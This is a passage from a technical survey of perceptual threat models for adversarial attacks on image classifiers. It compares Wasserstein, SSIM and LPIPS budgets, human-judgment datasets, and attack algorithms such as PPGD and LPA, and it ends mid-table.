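Hu and colleagues corrected the definition by adding two conditions to the budget. An attacker may use an image z in place of x if it meets all three:

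$$W_p(x,z) \le \epsilon, \qquad \sum_i z_i = \sum_i x_i, \qquad 0 \le z_i \le 1 \ \text{ for every pixel } i$$

The second condition requires the attacked image to have the same total intensity as the original. The third keeps every pixel value in the valid range, so the attacker can't add intensity to a pixel that is already white. The subscript p is the order of the distance, which is 1 in most of this work. Hu and colleagues note that the original attack algorithm already preserved the total, since it multiplied its output by the original image's intensity. The flaw was in the definition, which did not require this, so a defense could withstand the algorithm's attacks and still fail on other images that the definition allowed.

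Read literally, the corrected formula still has a gap for color images, because Hu and colleagues scale each channel separately but fix only the total over all three. Brightening the red channel and dimming the blue one by the same amount would then add nothing to the distance. Their stated rule that intensity moves only within a channel excludes this if each channel also keeps its own total. Wu and colleagues avoid the brightness problem by not scaling the images. Two images with different totals then have no Wasserstein distance between them, so a dimmed copy is never allowed.

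A drawback of the corrected definition is that it fixes the total pixel intensity, so it doesn't allow a photograph to be darkened by 4%, whatever the budget. The usual Lp bounds also exclude this mild change.

### Three units for the same radius

The three groups report their radii on different scales. Wong and colleagues report the fraction of intensity multiplied by the distance moved. Wu and colleagues set the budget for unscaled images at ε times the image's total intensity and report ε, which is the same number. Hu and colleagues compute a separately scaled distance for each color channel and add the three. In most of their results, they then multiply the radius by the number of pixels.

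| Change | Wong and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues, by definition | Hu and colleagues, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of a digit's intensity moves one pixel | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 78 |
| 10% of the intensity in each channel of a CIFAR-10 photograph moves one pixel | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 307 or 922 |

The 78 comes from the 784 pixels in a digit. For the photograph, the printed number depends on whether the pixel count is the 1,024 positions or all 3,072 color values. A reader who compares accuracy "at radius 0.1" across these papers without converting the radii may be comparing attacks of quite different sizes.

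The cost matrix affects the scale as well. Levine and Feizi measure the distance between pixels by horizontal and vertical steps, so a diagonal neighbor is 2 away instead of 1.41. Their distances can be up to √2 times the Euclidean distances, and they divide their results by √2 before comparing them with those of Wong and colleagues. The order p also matters because at order 2 the cost of a move is the square of its length, so moving one unit of intensity by ten pixels has a cost of 100 instead of 10.

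### Ordinary shifts, rotations and blurs

Hu and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between images and versions of them altered by some common changes, averaged over the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. They give the size of a shift as a percentage of the image's width (28 pixels for MNIST, 32 for CIFAR-10) and the size of a blur as the width of the blurring window in pixels.

| Change | MNIST, L2 | MNIST, Wasserstein | CIFAR-10, L2 | CIFAR-10, Wasserstein |
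|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift 5% | 5.2 | 1.0 | 41.0 | 1.0 |
| Shift 10% | 8.1 | 2.2 | 61.6 | 2.0 |
| Shift 20% | 10.3 | 4.2 | 82.6 | 3.7 |
| Rotation 5° | 3.7 | 0.5 | 38.4 | 0.8 |
| Rotation 10° | 5.4 | 0.8 | 54.8 | 1.6 |
| Rotation 20° | 7.8 | 1.5 | 71.4 | 2.8 |
| Blur, width 3 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 14.8 | 0.8 |
| Blur, width 5 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 25.4 | 1.6 |
| Blur, width 7 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 31.3 | 2.2 |

The Wasserstein and L2 distances have different units, so only their growth can be compared. When a shift becomes four times as long, the Wasserstein distance roughly quadruples while the L2 distance doubles. The L2 figures for CIFAR-10 evidently come from rescaled pixel values, because two images with 3,072 values between 0 and 1 can't have an L2 distance above 55.4.

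The Wasserstein distance therefore tracks the size of a shift or rotation better than L2 does. But all of these changes far exceed the budgets Wu and colleagues used against CIFAR-10 classifiers. The smallest CIFAR-10 entry, 0.8, is more than fifty times their largest budget of 0.005, even after dividing by three for the difference in units. Hu and colleagues attack at much larger radii, up to 1,600 as printed. By their definition that is about 0.5 or 1.6, depending on the pixel count, so their largest budgets are roughly the same size as the smaller entries.

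Within a budget as small as 0.005, an attacker can't shift the picture noticeably but can rearrange a little intensity in any pattern at all. Wu and colleagues describe the threat model as a relaxation of spatial transformations, since it also allows a pixel's intensity to split and go in several directions. A shift, by contrast, moves everything the same way. Hu and colleagues suggest adding a limit on how much the movements differ from one another:

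$$\sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\,\|j-i\|^2 \;-\; \Big\|\sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\,(j-i)\Big\|^2$$

Here i and j are pixel positions and the plan sums to 1, so the expression is the variance of the displacement. In the 11-pixel example, the variance is 0 for the shift and about 11.7 for the spread. Limiting it would exclude many scattered changes and keep the shifts. Hu and colleagues did not implement this limit because the resulting set is no longer convex and does not fit their search algorithm.

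### Local transport

A full transport plan has one entry for every pair of pixels in a channel. For a 224 × 224 color image, the plan has about 7.5 billion entries and takes 28.1 GB of memory, according to Wu's thesis, which was too much for most graphics processors at the time. Wong and colleagues therefore let intensity move only within a small square around each pixel, and the later attacks use the same restriction. With a 5 × 5 square, each pixel has at most 25 destinations, and the plan for the same image has fewer than 4 million entries.

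An attack restricted to local transport still finds only images within the original budget, because the restriction removes transport plans and adds none. Hu and colleagues point out that a 5 × 5 square can represent shifts of at most two pixels. Two of the three shifts in their CIFAR-10 measurements exceed this limit, the 10% shift at 3.2 pixels and the 20% shift at 6.4. A 10-degree rotation also exceeds it, moving the middle of each edge by about 2.8 pixels. Raising the budget would not let the attack produce these changes, so the attack can overstate a classifier's robustness at large radii. The restriction probably matters less at small radii, since moving one unit by ten pixels uses as much of the budget as moving ten units by one pixel.

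### Wasserstein distances between datasets

A separate line of research, Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization, uses the same mathematics for a different purpose. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, study the worst average loss over all data distributions Q that lie close to the distribution P of the available examples:

$$\sup_{Q:\, W_p(P,Q) \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\text{loss}\big]$$

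The transport plan now moves whole labeled images to turn one dataset into another. The transport cost between an image and an altered version is an ordinary Lp norm, which does not depend on where pixels sit in the picture, so a one-pixel shift counts as just as large a change as it does under an Lp bound.

With p set to infinity, no image may move further than ε, which is the standard Lp threat model. With a finite p, the budget applies to the dataset on average, so the attacker can spend it unevenly. For p = 2 and ε = 0.5, for example, an attacker could leave three-quarters of the images alone and change the rest by an L2 distance of 1, since the average squared distance is then 0.25, which equals ε². The attacks by Le and colleagues use this freedom by also choosing how much of each image's weight to move. Le and colleagues place a 2018 adversarial training method by Sinha and colleagues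 in the same line of work. A defense of this kind may have "Wasserstein" in its name without protecting against the image-level attacks of Wong, Wu and Hu.

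## How closely each distance matches human judgment

Sharif and colleagues tested Lp norms by asking people to label altered images. Researchers more often test whether a distance is "perceptual" by asking people how alike two images look. They use two kinds of experiment, and the results depend a good deal on the choice.

### Forced choices and brief glimpses

In a 2AFC test, the experimenter computes the distance from a reference image to each of two altered versions and checks whether the version people judged more similar to the reference has the smaller distance. Guessing gives a score of 50%.

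Zhang and colleagues score a metric by the share of people who agree with it. If four of five people pick version A, a metric that favors A gets 80% credit. They compute the human score in the same way. Two people from this group each pick A with probability 0.8, so they agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The human score is therefore not a ceiling, since a metric that always matched the majority would beat it.

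Researchers ask people for comparisons because people struggle to put consistent numbers on how similar two images are, as *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) notes. But people can still choose which aspect of the images to compare. For example, Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, and either answer is reasonable. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* therefore names an aspect in each question, such as lighting, pose or background, and trains a metric that takes the named aspect as a text prompt.

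A just-noticeable-difference (JND) test leaves less room for interpretation. People see two images briefly, one after the other, and say whether they were the same. In the version by Zhang and colleagues, each image appeared for one second, with a quarter-second gap between them. Each participant judged 160 distorted pairs and 40 check pairs (32 identical and eight with heavy noise). Participants called 27.9% of the distorted pairs "same". They called 70.4% of the check pairs "same", although 80% were identical, so they must have called at least 12% of the identical pairs different.

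Metrics that score well on the forced-choice test also tend to score well on the JND test. The correlation between the two scores was 0.928 across the networks and distances that Zhang and colleagues compared.

### BAPPS and low-level similarity

The Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity dataset (BAPPS), which Zhang and colleagues collected for LPIPS, has 484,000 human judgments on patches of 64 × 64 pixels. Some patches have ordinary distortions such as noise, blur, color shifts, warping and JPEG compression. Others have artifacts from small image-repair networks. Still others come from real software that sharpens, colorizes or deblurs images or fills in missing video frames. Zhang and colleagues chose small patches so that people would judge low-level qualities such as texture and sharpness instead of the objects in the scene.

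| Distance | Ordinary distortions | Network artifacts | Real software | Average of all six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 59.9% | 77.8% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 60.3% | 79.1% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| Untrained network | 60.5% | 80.7% | 61.1% | 64.3% |
| AlexNet, all weights at 1 | 70.6% | 83.1% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| AlexNet LPIPS, learned weights | 73.9% | 83.4% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
| People | 80.8% | 84.4% | 69.5% | 73.9% |

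L2 and SSIM cover about 55% of the gap between guessing and the human score, and LPIPS covers about 83%. LPIPS's learned weights have an advantage in the first two columns because Zhang and colleagues trained them on the same types of distortion. On the output of real software, they score only 0.3 points higher than the plain activations, which supports Laidlaw and colleagues' decision to leave them out.

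SSIM matches human judgment no better than L2 does on BAPPS. Zhang and colleagues point out that SSIM was not designed for geometric distortions, which BAPPS includes. They also found that deep features treat blur as a larger change than SSIM does.

An untrained network scores only about a point more than L2, so most of the agreement comes from training on images rather than from the network's layout. The training doesn't need labels, as networks that learned by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs did almost as well as classifiers. Among these networks, those that classified objects better also tended to agree better with people. Fu and colleagues cite later work in which this correlation eventually stops holding as vision models improve.

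### NIGHTS and whole pictures

Fu and colleagues collected the judgments behind DreamSim in a dataset called NIGHTS. They used the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to make 100,000 trios of images, each from a single prompt. The images in a trio might show the same kind of flower from different angles, in different colors or in different numbers. Fu and colleagues then ran ten rounds of forced choices and dropped a trio as soon as two people disagreed about it, which left 20,019 trios. They discarded all answers from the roughly one fifth of participants who failed a check question.

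This filter removes the hard cases and leaves only trios on which people agree, so scores on NIGHTS are not comparable with scores on BAPPS, where people often disagree.

Fu and colleagues also tested the metrics on TID2013 and KADID-10k, two older collections in which people rated the quality of distorted photographs. The figures for these collections are rank correlations, where 1 means the metric orders the images as people do. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is a logarithmic version of mean squared error, so it ranks images of the same size exactly as L2 does.

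| Distance | NIGHTS, agreement | TID2013, rank correlation | KADID-10k, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 57.1% | 0.687 | 0.676 |
| SSIM | 57.3% | 0.720 | 0.724 |
| LPIPS | 70.7% | 0.838 | 0.883 |
| DISTS | 86.0% | 0.794 | 0.867 |
| DreamSim's three encoders before tuning | 90.8% | 0.757 | 0.812 |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.814 | 0.868 |

Most of DreamSim's lead on NIGHTS comes from the large pretrained encoders, which score 90.8% without any training on human judgments. The rest comes from tuning on trios made in the same way as the test trios. LPIPS scores slightly higher than DreamSim on the two quality collections.

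NIGHTS measures what Fu and colleagues call mid-level similarity, which covers pose, viewpoint, layout, color and shape. Tuning on it improved agreement with BAPPS for nearly every encoder but reduced agreement with THINGS, a dataset of judgments about which objects are alike as concepts. In 2025, Croce and colleagues also found that agreement differed between datasets. The DINO encoder, without tuning, matched 90.2% of human choices in NIGHTS and 71.5% in BAPPS, while one version of CLIP matched 85.1% and 69.1%. Versions of these encoders trained to resist attack agreed with people more closely on both datasets.

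An ordinary adversarial change is a faint pattern spread over the image that leaves pose and layout unchanged. BAPPS is therefore closer to the problem than NIGHTS, though none of the distortions in BAPPS come from an attack on a classifier. A high score on NIGHTS is weak evidence that a metric will be sensitive to adversarial noise. When Fu and colleagues looked for image pairs on which DreamSim and other metrics disagreed, they found DreamSim less sensitive to fine structural changes that preserve the overall appearance, such as changes in the width of honeycomb cells.

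### Why a good ranking does not give a good budget

A forced-choice score depends only on how a metric orders two versions of the same reference image. A threat model also needs the same budget to allow roughly the same amount of visible change in every image. Suppose a metric gives a barely visible change a distance of 0.1 in one photograph and 0.5 in another. It could still order every pair of versions correctly and score 100%, but a budget of 0.3 would allow visible changes to the first photograph and forbid invisible changes to the second.

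JND tests are more useful for setting a budget, but their results depend on the viewing conditions. In a test by Fu and colleagues, people saw each image for half a second, with an unrelated image between the two they had to compare. They called 20.4% of the pairs identical, although Stable Diffusion had generated the two images separately. Most people could probably have told the images in many of these pairs apart side by side.

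*Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) shows that people can judge images to be the same even when the images are not indistinguishable. Metamers are physically different images that people take to be the same. When people compared original scenes with generated versions, PSNR did not predict which ones they would call the same, but a low DreamSim distance did. The paper concludes that people relied on their understanding of the scene and not on pixel details, and recommends DreamSim to researchers who want to control how often people answer "same".

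These images were not adversarial, and the generated scenes probably differ from the originals much more than images attacked within the usual budgets would. The result supports DreamSim as a measure of whether people see two pictures as the same scene. A budget based on that judgment could allow changes that people would notice if they looked closely, so it would not define the imperceptible changes that Laidlaw and colleagues want to capture.

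### Seven attacks, each seen for one second

Laidlaw and colleagues ran a JND test directly on adversarial images. They used photographs from ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet category, and seven attacks, each at three strengths. Two were the usual L-infinity and L2 attacks. The JPEG attack changes the frequency components that JPEG compression stores, StAdv displaces pixels by small amounts, and ReColorAdv applies a single change of colors across the image. The last two, Perceptual PGD (PPGD) and the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), search for adversarial images within a set LPIPS distance of the original, computed with AlexNet. They ran each attack on a classifier trained to resist it.

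Participants on an online platform saw the original and the attacked image in random order, for one second each, with a quarter-second blank screen in between, and answered "same" or "different". They answered "different" for 4.1% of the pairs that were identical, which gives a baseline for the attacks. The table shows how often they answered "different" for each attack, with the budget in parentheses. The L2 budgets are for pixel values between 0 and 1.

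| Attack | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 7% (2/255) | 11% (4/255) | 39% (8/255) |
| L2 | 8% (2.4) | 12% (4.7) | 51% (9.4) |
| JPEG | 6% (0.0625) | 16% (0.125) | 51% (0.25) |
| StAdv | 8% (0.025) | 17% (0.05) | 37% (0.1) |
| ReColorAdv | 14% (0.03) | 42% (0.06) | 75% (0.12) |
| PPGD | 7% (0.25) | 9% (0.5) | 25% (1) |
| LPA | 14% (0.25) | 27% (0.5) | 45% (1) |

At the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, people reported a difference under the L-infinity attack only slightly more often than they did for identical images. At 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, they noticed the attack 39% of the time on these photographs, which are larger than CIFAR-10 images. Laidlaw and colleagues describe budgets with the same label as similarly perceptible across attacks, but people noticed the medium-budget attacks between 9% and 42% of the time, depending on the attack.

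The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 image pairs, or five answers per pair. That averages about 133 pairs and 670 answers for each of the 21 combinations of attack and strength. Laidlaw and colleagues also give a figure of about 1,000 answers per combination, which would total 21,000. With 670 independent answers, a rate of 10% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so small differences between neighboring rates in the table mean little.

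Laidlaw and colleagues then computed the average distance between original and attacked images for each combination, and correlated it with the share of "different" answers. They did this for L2, SSIM, and LPIPS with several trained and untrained networks. LPIPS with a trained AlexNet matched human judgment best, at r = 0.94, and a trained ResNet-50 came close. Even LPIPS with an untrained network did better than L2.

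L2's weakness likely comes from its scale, which changes from one kind of attack to another. When Laidlaw and colleagues measured attacks of similar visibility, the Lp distances varied widely, while LPIPS gave comparable values. This is an advantage for LPIPS because a single budget has to cover many kinds of change.

### What a correlation of 0.94 leaves open

The figure of 0.94 describes 21 averages, and a distance can track averages well while being a poor guide to single images. Suppose half of the photographs show clear sky, where people notice any change with a distance above 0.2, and half show gravel, where they notice only changes above 0.6. If an attack changes every image by a distance of 0.1, then 0.4, then 0.7, people notice none of the changes at the first setting, half at the second and all at the third, so the correlation between the averages is 1. But at 0.4 the distance is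 the same for every image, so it can't be used to identify which ones look altered, and no single budget suits both sky and gravel.

Real images probably differ less sharply than this, and LPIPS may account for some of the difference between sky and gravel, but the published correlation doesn't show how much. Laidlaw and colleagues released the images and answers, so other researchers can check the fit for each image. Each image's rate would be a rough estimate, though, because each pair has only five answers.

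Testing each attack at three strengths also raises the correlation, because making an attack stronger almost always increases both its visibility and its distance, under any sensible distance. A harder test is whether different attacks at the same distance are equally visible. PPGD and LPA allow a rough version of this test because they share the same LPIPS budgets. At a budget of 0.5, people noticed PPGD 9% of the time and LPA 27%.

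Part of this gap may come from PPGD stopping at distances below its budget. But people also noticed LPA at a budget of 0.25 more often than PPGD at 0.5 (14% against 9%). Unless PPGD used less than half its budget on average, LPIPS ranks these two sets of images in the wrong order.

People who saw each image for one second noticed more than a quarter of the changes made by LPA at 0.5, so it is hard to call the attack imperceptible, as Laidlaw and colleagues do. A viewer with more time, or with both images side by side, would probably notice more. The study covers only photographs from ImageNet-100, but Laidlaw and colleagues also use a budget of 0.5 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images.

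Five of the seven attacks ignore LPIPS, so their images were not designed to exploit it. PPGD and LPA search within an LPIPS budget, but mainly to fool the classifier. A correlation measured on images from these seven attacks may not hold for images that a different search could find within the same LPIPS budget.

### Evidence on the Wasserstein distance

None of the seven attacks in this study uses a Wasserstein budget, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues tested the Wasserstein distance against their human judgments. The main argument for it as a perceptual measure is that it tracks the size of shifts and rotations well.

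In *Can perceptual similarity metrics be used to compare adversarial attacks?*, Bezirganyan (2023) tried to work around the lack of a common scale by using LPIPS in place of human judgment. If LPIPS measures visibility fairly for both Lp and Wasserstein attacks, researchers could use it to tell which attack changes an image less. But images designed to fool a classifier may also fool the network inside LPIPS, which would distort the comparison.

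To test whether distance metrics measure adversarial changes fairly, Bezirganyan attacked a VGG classifier on photographs from ten ImageNet categories. Each attacked image had a control, made by adding a change computed for one photograph to another. With the L-infinity attack, the classifier got 99% of the attacked images wrong but only 7.2% of the controls. Since the changes in both groups are of the same kind and size, a fair metric should give both groups similar distances from their originals.

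The test compares the two sets of LPIPS scores by how far, on average, scores in one set would have to move to match the other. This is also a Wasserstein distance, but between sets of scores rather than images. Bezirganyan chose the Wasserstein budgets so that those attacks fooled the classifier about as often as the L-infinity attack did. Each attack's budget is in its own units.

| Attack | Budget | Gap in LPIPS scores, AlexNet | Gap in LPIPS scores, SqueezeNet |
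|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity PGD | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Wasserstein, method of Wu and colleagues | 0.0335 | 0.157 | 0.181 |
| Wasserstein, method of Hu and colleagues | 0.32143 | 0.513 | 0.259 |

For the L-infinity attack, LPIPS gave attacked images and controls nearly the same scores when it used a different network from the one under attack. With VGG activations, the gap rose to 0.181. For both Wasserstein attacks, the gap was large with every network. Bezirganyan concludes that the attacks fool LPIPS as well as the classifier, so researchers cannot use it to compare Wasserstein attacks with others and still need to survey people.

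The conclusion depends on the controls looking about as altered as the attacked images, which is doubtful for Wasserstein attacks. A Wasserstein attack moves intensity already in the picture, so its changes tend to follow the picture's bright areas and edges. The same change added to a different photograph may land on a smooth wall or a patch of sky, where people see it more easily. Bezirganyan acknowledges that the changes may be more visible in the controls than in the attacked images. If so, part of the gap reflects a difference that people would also see.

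Some of Bezirganyan's other results fit this reading. At a very small budget, the attack by Hu and colleagues produced images with lower LPIPS scores than the controls, as expected if the changes were better hidden. At the budget in the table, the scores fell into two groups. In Bezirganyan's examples, images with a score below 0.2 are almost indistinguishable from the originals, and those above 0.2 have obvious distortions. LPIPS seems to have tracked visibility quite well within this one attack, though the evidence is one researcher's judgment of a handful of images.

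The obvious distortions also count against the Wasserstein distance, because images that looked nearly untouched and images that looked badly damaged were within the same budget. This does not prove that the distance ranks images badly, since the attack may not have used the whole budget on every image.

An easy first test would be to score the Wasserstein distance on the BAPPS dataset, whose human judgments already cover shifts and warps. The main obstacle is that many of the dataset's brightness, color and contrast distortions change a patch's total intensity, and scaling the patches to equal intensity would bring back the brightness flaw that Hu and colleagues found.

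## Attacks bounded by SSIM or LPIPS

Under a perceptual bound, the attacker solves the same problem as under an Lp bound, with a different distance d:

$$\max_{z}\; L(f(z), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x,z) \le \epsilon$$

SSIM and LPIPS have no simple projection formula like those for L2 and L-infinity, so attackers choose steps that respect the limit, add a penalty for exceeding it, or approximate the projection.

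### SSIM as a guide and as a penalty

Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual quality-preserving black-box attack against deep learning image classifiers*, considered an attacker who can only send images to the classifier and read the probabilities it returns. Estimating the gradient of the loss this way takes many queries. To reduce them, the attack chooses which pixels to query using the gradient of SSIM, which can be computed from the original and modified images alone.

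At each step, the attacker excludes the third of the pixels to which SSIM is most sensitive, picks 20 of the rest at random, and changes each by one level out of 255. The attacker queries the classifier with this change and with its opposite, and keeps whichever lowers the loss more. The loss is low when the classifier favors the wrong label the attacker wants. If neither change lowers the loss, the attacker draws another 20 pixels, and after 20 failed draws accepts a change anyway to avoid getting stuck. The attack counts as a failure if SSIM drops below 0.95.

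The pixels that remain lie mostly on edges and textures, where SSIM penalizes changes less. Gragnaniello and colleagues found that the classifier relies heavily on the same areas. On 98.6% of CIFAR-10 images, their attack made an undefended network assign a probability above 0.9 to the class it had considered least likely. The attack used an average of 1,593 queries, while the successful method with the next fewest needed 5,467. On a face recognition system, drawing pixels from the whole image instead of the low-response part cut the success rate from 94.2% to 72.0%, so the SSIM gradient contributes to the attack's success.

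Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, attacked adversarially trained classifiers with full access to their weights. They limit SSIM's luminance term l and its contrast-structure term cs separately, because each limit alone gives a convex set. Leaving out two technical conditions, the attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \max_{\lambda_1,\lambda_2 \ge 0}\; \ell(x,\delta) + \lambda_1(\zeta_1 - l) + \lambda_2(\zeta_2 - cs)$$

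The loss ℓ is zero once the classifier misclassifies the image, and ζ₁ and ζ₂ are the lowest values allowed for the two terms. During the search, each weight λ grows while its term is below the limit and shrinks once the term is above it. This does not guarantee that the final image meets the limits exactly.

As written, these formulas use one mean and one variance for a whole color channel, whereas the original SSIM uses small windows, so the attack is much closer to an L2 attack than it would be with the original SSIM. The limit on cs bounds the squared size of the change, apart from any uniform shift in brightness, relative to the contrast of the whole image. Noise in a clear sky therefore counts as much as the same noise in grass. For a CIFAR-10 photograph whose values have a standard deviation of 0.25, the limit of 0.99 that Hameed and György use allows an L2 change of about 2, four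 times the usual L2 budget.

With budgets this loose, the attacks succeed easily. PGD fooled a digit classifier on only 7% of images at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the budget used in its training. The SSIM attack fooled the same classifier on nearly all images, and on more than 80% with an SSIM of at least 0.8. On CIFAR-10, the SSIM attack fooled three adversarially trained networks on every image tested. The networks had trained on a different set of changes, so this shows only that their protection doesn't extend to the new set.

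Hameed and György compared an SSIM attack with the elastic net attack, an older method that penalizes the L1 and L2 norms. The elastic net attack turned a handwritten 3 into an almost unrecognizable image with an SSIM of 0.39. The SSIM attack, starting from that image, reached 0.58 and left the digit readable, although the two images are almost equally far from the original in L1, L2 and L-infinity. However, they could see the changes in some CIFAR-10 images with an SSIM above 0.95, and they judged 0.7 high enough for the object to stay recognizable. Limits in this range therefore suit a threat model that preserves labels but allows visible changes.

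*Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* (2021) limits the same two terms but makes the attack a convex quadratic program, for which a standard solver is guaranteed to find the best solution. Because the loss of a deep network is not convex, this guarantee applies only to a simplified version of the attack. The paper's example is a digit 4 that the attack altered to an SSIM of 0.95 with the original.

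### Perceptual PGD

Laidlaw and colleagues designed both LPIPS attacks used in their human study. Like PGD, PPGD alternates between a step and a projection, but it needs new versions of both.

To find the best step, the attack treats the loss and the LPIPS features as linear near the current image. A small pixel change δ then raises the loss by g·δ, where g is the gradient, and moves the feature vector φ by Jδ. J is the Jacobian, a table with one row per activation and one column per pixel value, whose entries give the rate at which each activation changes with each pixel. The attack looks for the δ that raises the loss most while moving the features by at most a step size η:

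$$\max_\delta \; g^\top \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|J\delta\|_2 \le \eta \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \delta^* = \eta\,\frac{(J^\top J)^{-1} g}{\|J (J^\top J)^{-1} g\|_2}$$

For example, an image with two pixels might have feature Jacobian J = diag(10, 1) and loss gradient g = (1, 1), with the feature distance limited to η = 1. Both pixels affect the loss equally, but the features respond ten times as strongly to the first. Here JᵀJ is diag(100, 1), so (JᵀJ)⁻¹g is (0.01, 1). Multiplying this by J gives (0.1, 1), which has length 1.005. Dividing (0.01, 1) by that length gives a step of about (0.01, 0.995), which raises the loss by about 1.005. A step along the plain gradient would change both pixels by about 0.1 before reaching the limit, and would raise the loss by only about 0.2.

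The attack therefore puts almost all of its change into the pixel to which the metric is least sensitive. This is the right behavior if people are also insensitive to changes in that pixel, but otherwise the attack has found a weakness in the metric. If the second entry of J were zero, the formula would allow an unlimited change to the second pixel, and LPIPS can have such zero-sensitivity directions. In practice, the linear approximation becomes inaccurate as the change grows, so the actual distance may still exceed the bound.

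For a 224 × 224 color image, JᵀJ has about 22.7 billion entries, which makes it too large to compute and invert at every step. PPGD instead solves JᵀJδ = g by the conjugate gradient method, which only needs the product of JᵀJ with one trial vector at a time. Each product takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The forward pass gives Jv by comparing the image's features with those of a copy shifted slightly along the trial vector v, and the backward pass multiplies the result by Jᵀ.

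Laidlaw and colleagues stop after five iterations. In the two-pixel example, the first iteration returns a multiple of the gradient and the second gives the exact answer. With 150,528 pixel values, five iterations can only partially correct the gradient. Stopping early probably also keeps the step from growing without limit in directions that don't change the distance.

After each step, PPGD projects the image back if it is over the budget. The Newton-type method computes the excess distance r = d − ε and the gradient of the distance at the current image, then moves the image against the gradient far enough to remove the excess if the slope stays constant. If the distance is 0.6, the budget is 0.5 and the gradient has length 2, the method moves the image by (0.1 + 0.01)/2 = 0.055, where 0.01 is a small overshoot. The projection usually takes two or three such moves.

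An alternative is to blend the attacked image with the original, using bisection to find a mixture that just meets the budget. This always works because the distance varies continuously and is zero at the original. But it searches only the straight line between the two images, so it may weaken the attack more than necessary.

### The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack

LPA lets the image leave the allowed set during the search and charges it for the excess:

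$$\max_z \; L(f(z), y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \|\phi(z)-\phi(x)\|_2 - \epsilon\big)$$

Both LPIPS attacks use a margin loss, the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the right one, which is positive when the classifier errs. The distance penalty is zero within the budget and grows in proportion to the excess beyond it. Penalizing the whole distance would favor perturbations smaller than the budget allows.

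The result depends on the penalty weight λ. Suppose that moving one unit further in LPIPS distance raises the loss by 3. With λ at 1, going over the budget still gains 2 per unit. With λ at 10, it loses 7, and the gradient points back toward the allowed set. A suitable value differs between images and classifiers, so LPA searches for it:

1. Add a little random noise to the original and set λ to 0.01.
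2. Take 40 gradient steps on the penalized loss. The attack scales each step to cover a chosen LPIPS distance, which shrinks from ε to a tenth of ε.
3. If the image is over the budget, multiply λ by ten.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been five rounds, each starting from the image that the previous one reached.
5. If the last image is still over the budget, project it back.

To set the size of a step, LPA makes a small trial move along the gradient, measures how fast the LPIPS distance grows, and divides the chosen distance by that rate. Unlike PPGD, it doesn't use JᵀJ to change the direction of the step. LPA may have an advantage when the set of allowed images is not convex, because it can pass through images outside the budget to reach others inside it. With a separate LPIPS network, LPA takes about 600 forward and 400 backward passes per image, while 40 steps of ordinary PGD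 take 40 of each. Adversarial training uses a faster variant, Fast-LPA, which skips the search and the projection.

LPA needs only the value and the gradient of the distance, so DreamSim could replace LPIPS in the formula. Laidlaw and colleagues note that their methods accept other neural distances. *R-LPIPS* (2023), for example, defines versions of PPGD and LPA that replace LPIPS with a metric hardened against attack.

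### Which network measures the distance

An LPIPS-bounded attack involves a classifier and a network that supplies the LPIPS activations. Laidlaw and colleagues call the attack self-bounded if the classifier also supplies the activations and externally bounded if a separate network does.

Under a self-bounded budget, the perturbations an attacker may use depend on the classifier being attacked. Suppose that the same faint noise produces an LPIPS distance of 0.1 in a stable classifier and 0.8 in a fragile one, whose activations react strongly to small changes. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker may use the noise against the stable classifier but not the fragile one, although testing the fragile one matters more.

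A self-bounded attacker is also more constrained than an externally bounded one. In a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the LPIPS layers include the last block, whose activations determine the output. A perturbation that barely changes those activations can barely change the output, except by changing their overall magnitude, which LPIPS normalizes away. An externally bounded attacker may find perturbations that greatly change the classifier's output but barely change the other network's activations.

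Laidlaw and colleagues measured the difference on ImageNet-100, using a ResNet-50 trained on LPIPS attacks. They set the external budget at 0.5 and the self-bounded budget at 0.25 because distances in AlexNet, the external network, tend to be about twice as large as in ResNet-50. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

| Attack | Projection | Self-bounded | Bounded by AlexNet |
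|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD | Bisection | 43.3% | 45.2% |
| PPGD | Newton | 49.7% | 28.7% |
| LPA | Bisection | 39.6% | 4.2% |
| LPA | Newton | 53.8% | 2.4% |

Under LPA, the same classifier appears moderately robust in one column and barely robust in the other. Part of the gap may come from training, if the classifier was trained on self-bounded attacks. The factor of two between the budgets is also only an average. Changing only the projection method shifts the self-bounded LPA result by 14 points. Each result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest figure in each column is the fairest summary of it.

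Laidlaw and colleagues use AlexNet for all their other evaluations. This gives every classifier the same allowed set and uses the network whose distances matched their human study best. But the low figures in the right-hand column depend on AlexNet's distances matching human perception, including on images that an attacker chose partly because their AlexNet distance was small.

### Success at equal visibility

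An attack can raise its success rate by making larger changes, so a fair comparison uses attacks that are equally visible. Laidlaw and colleagues could compare attacks this way because their human study measured how often people noticed each attack at each strength. They recorded each attack's success rate against a classifier trained to resist that attack. The table groups these success rates by the share of people who noticed a difference.

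| Attack | 6–9% noticed | 11–17% noticed | 37–51% noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 30.4% | 44.3% | 55.7% |
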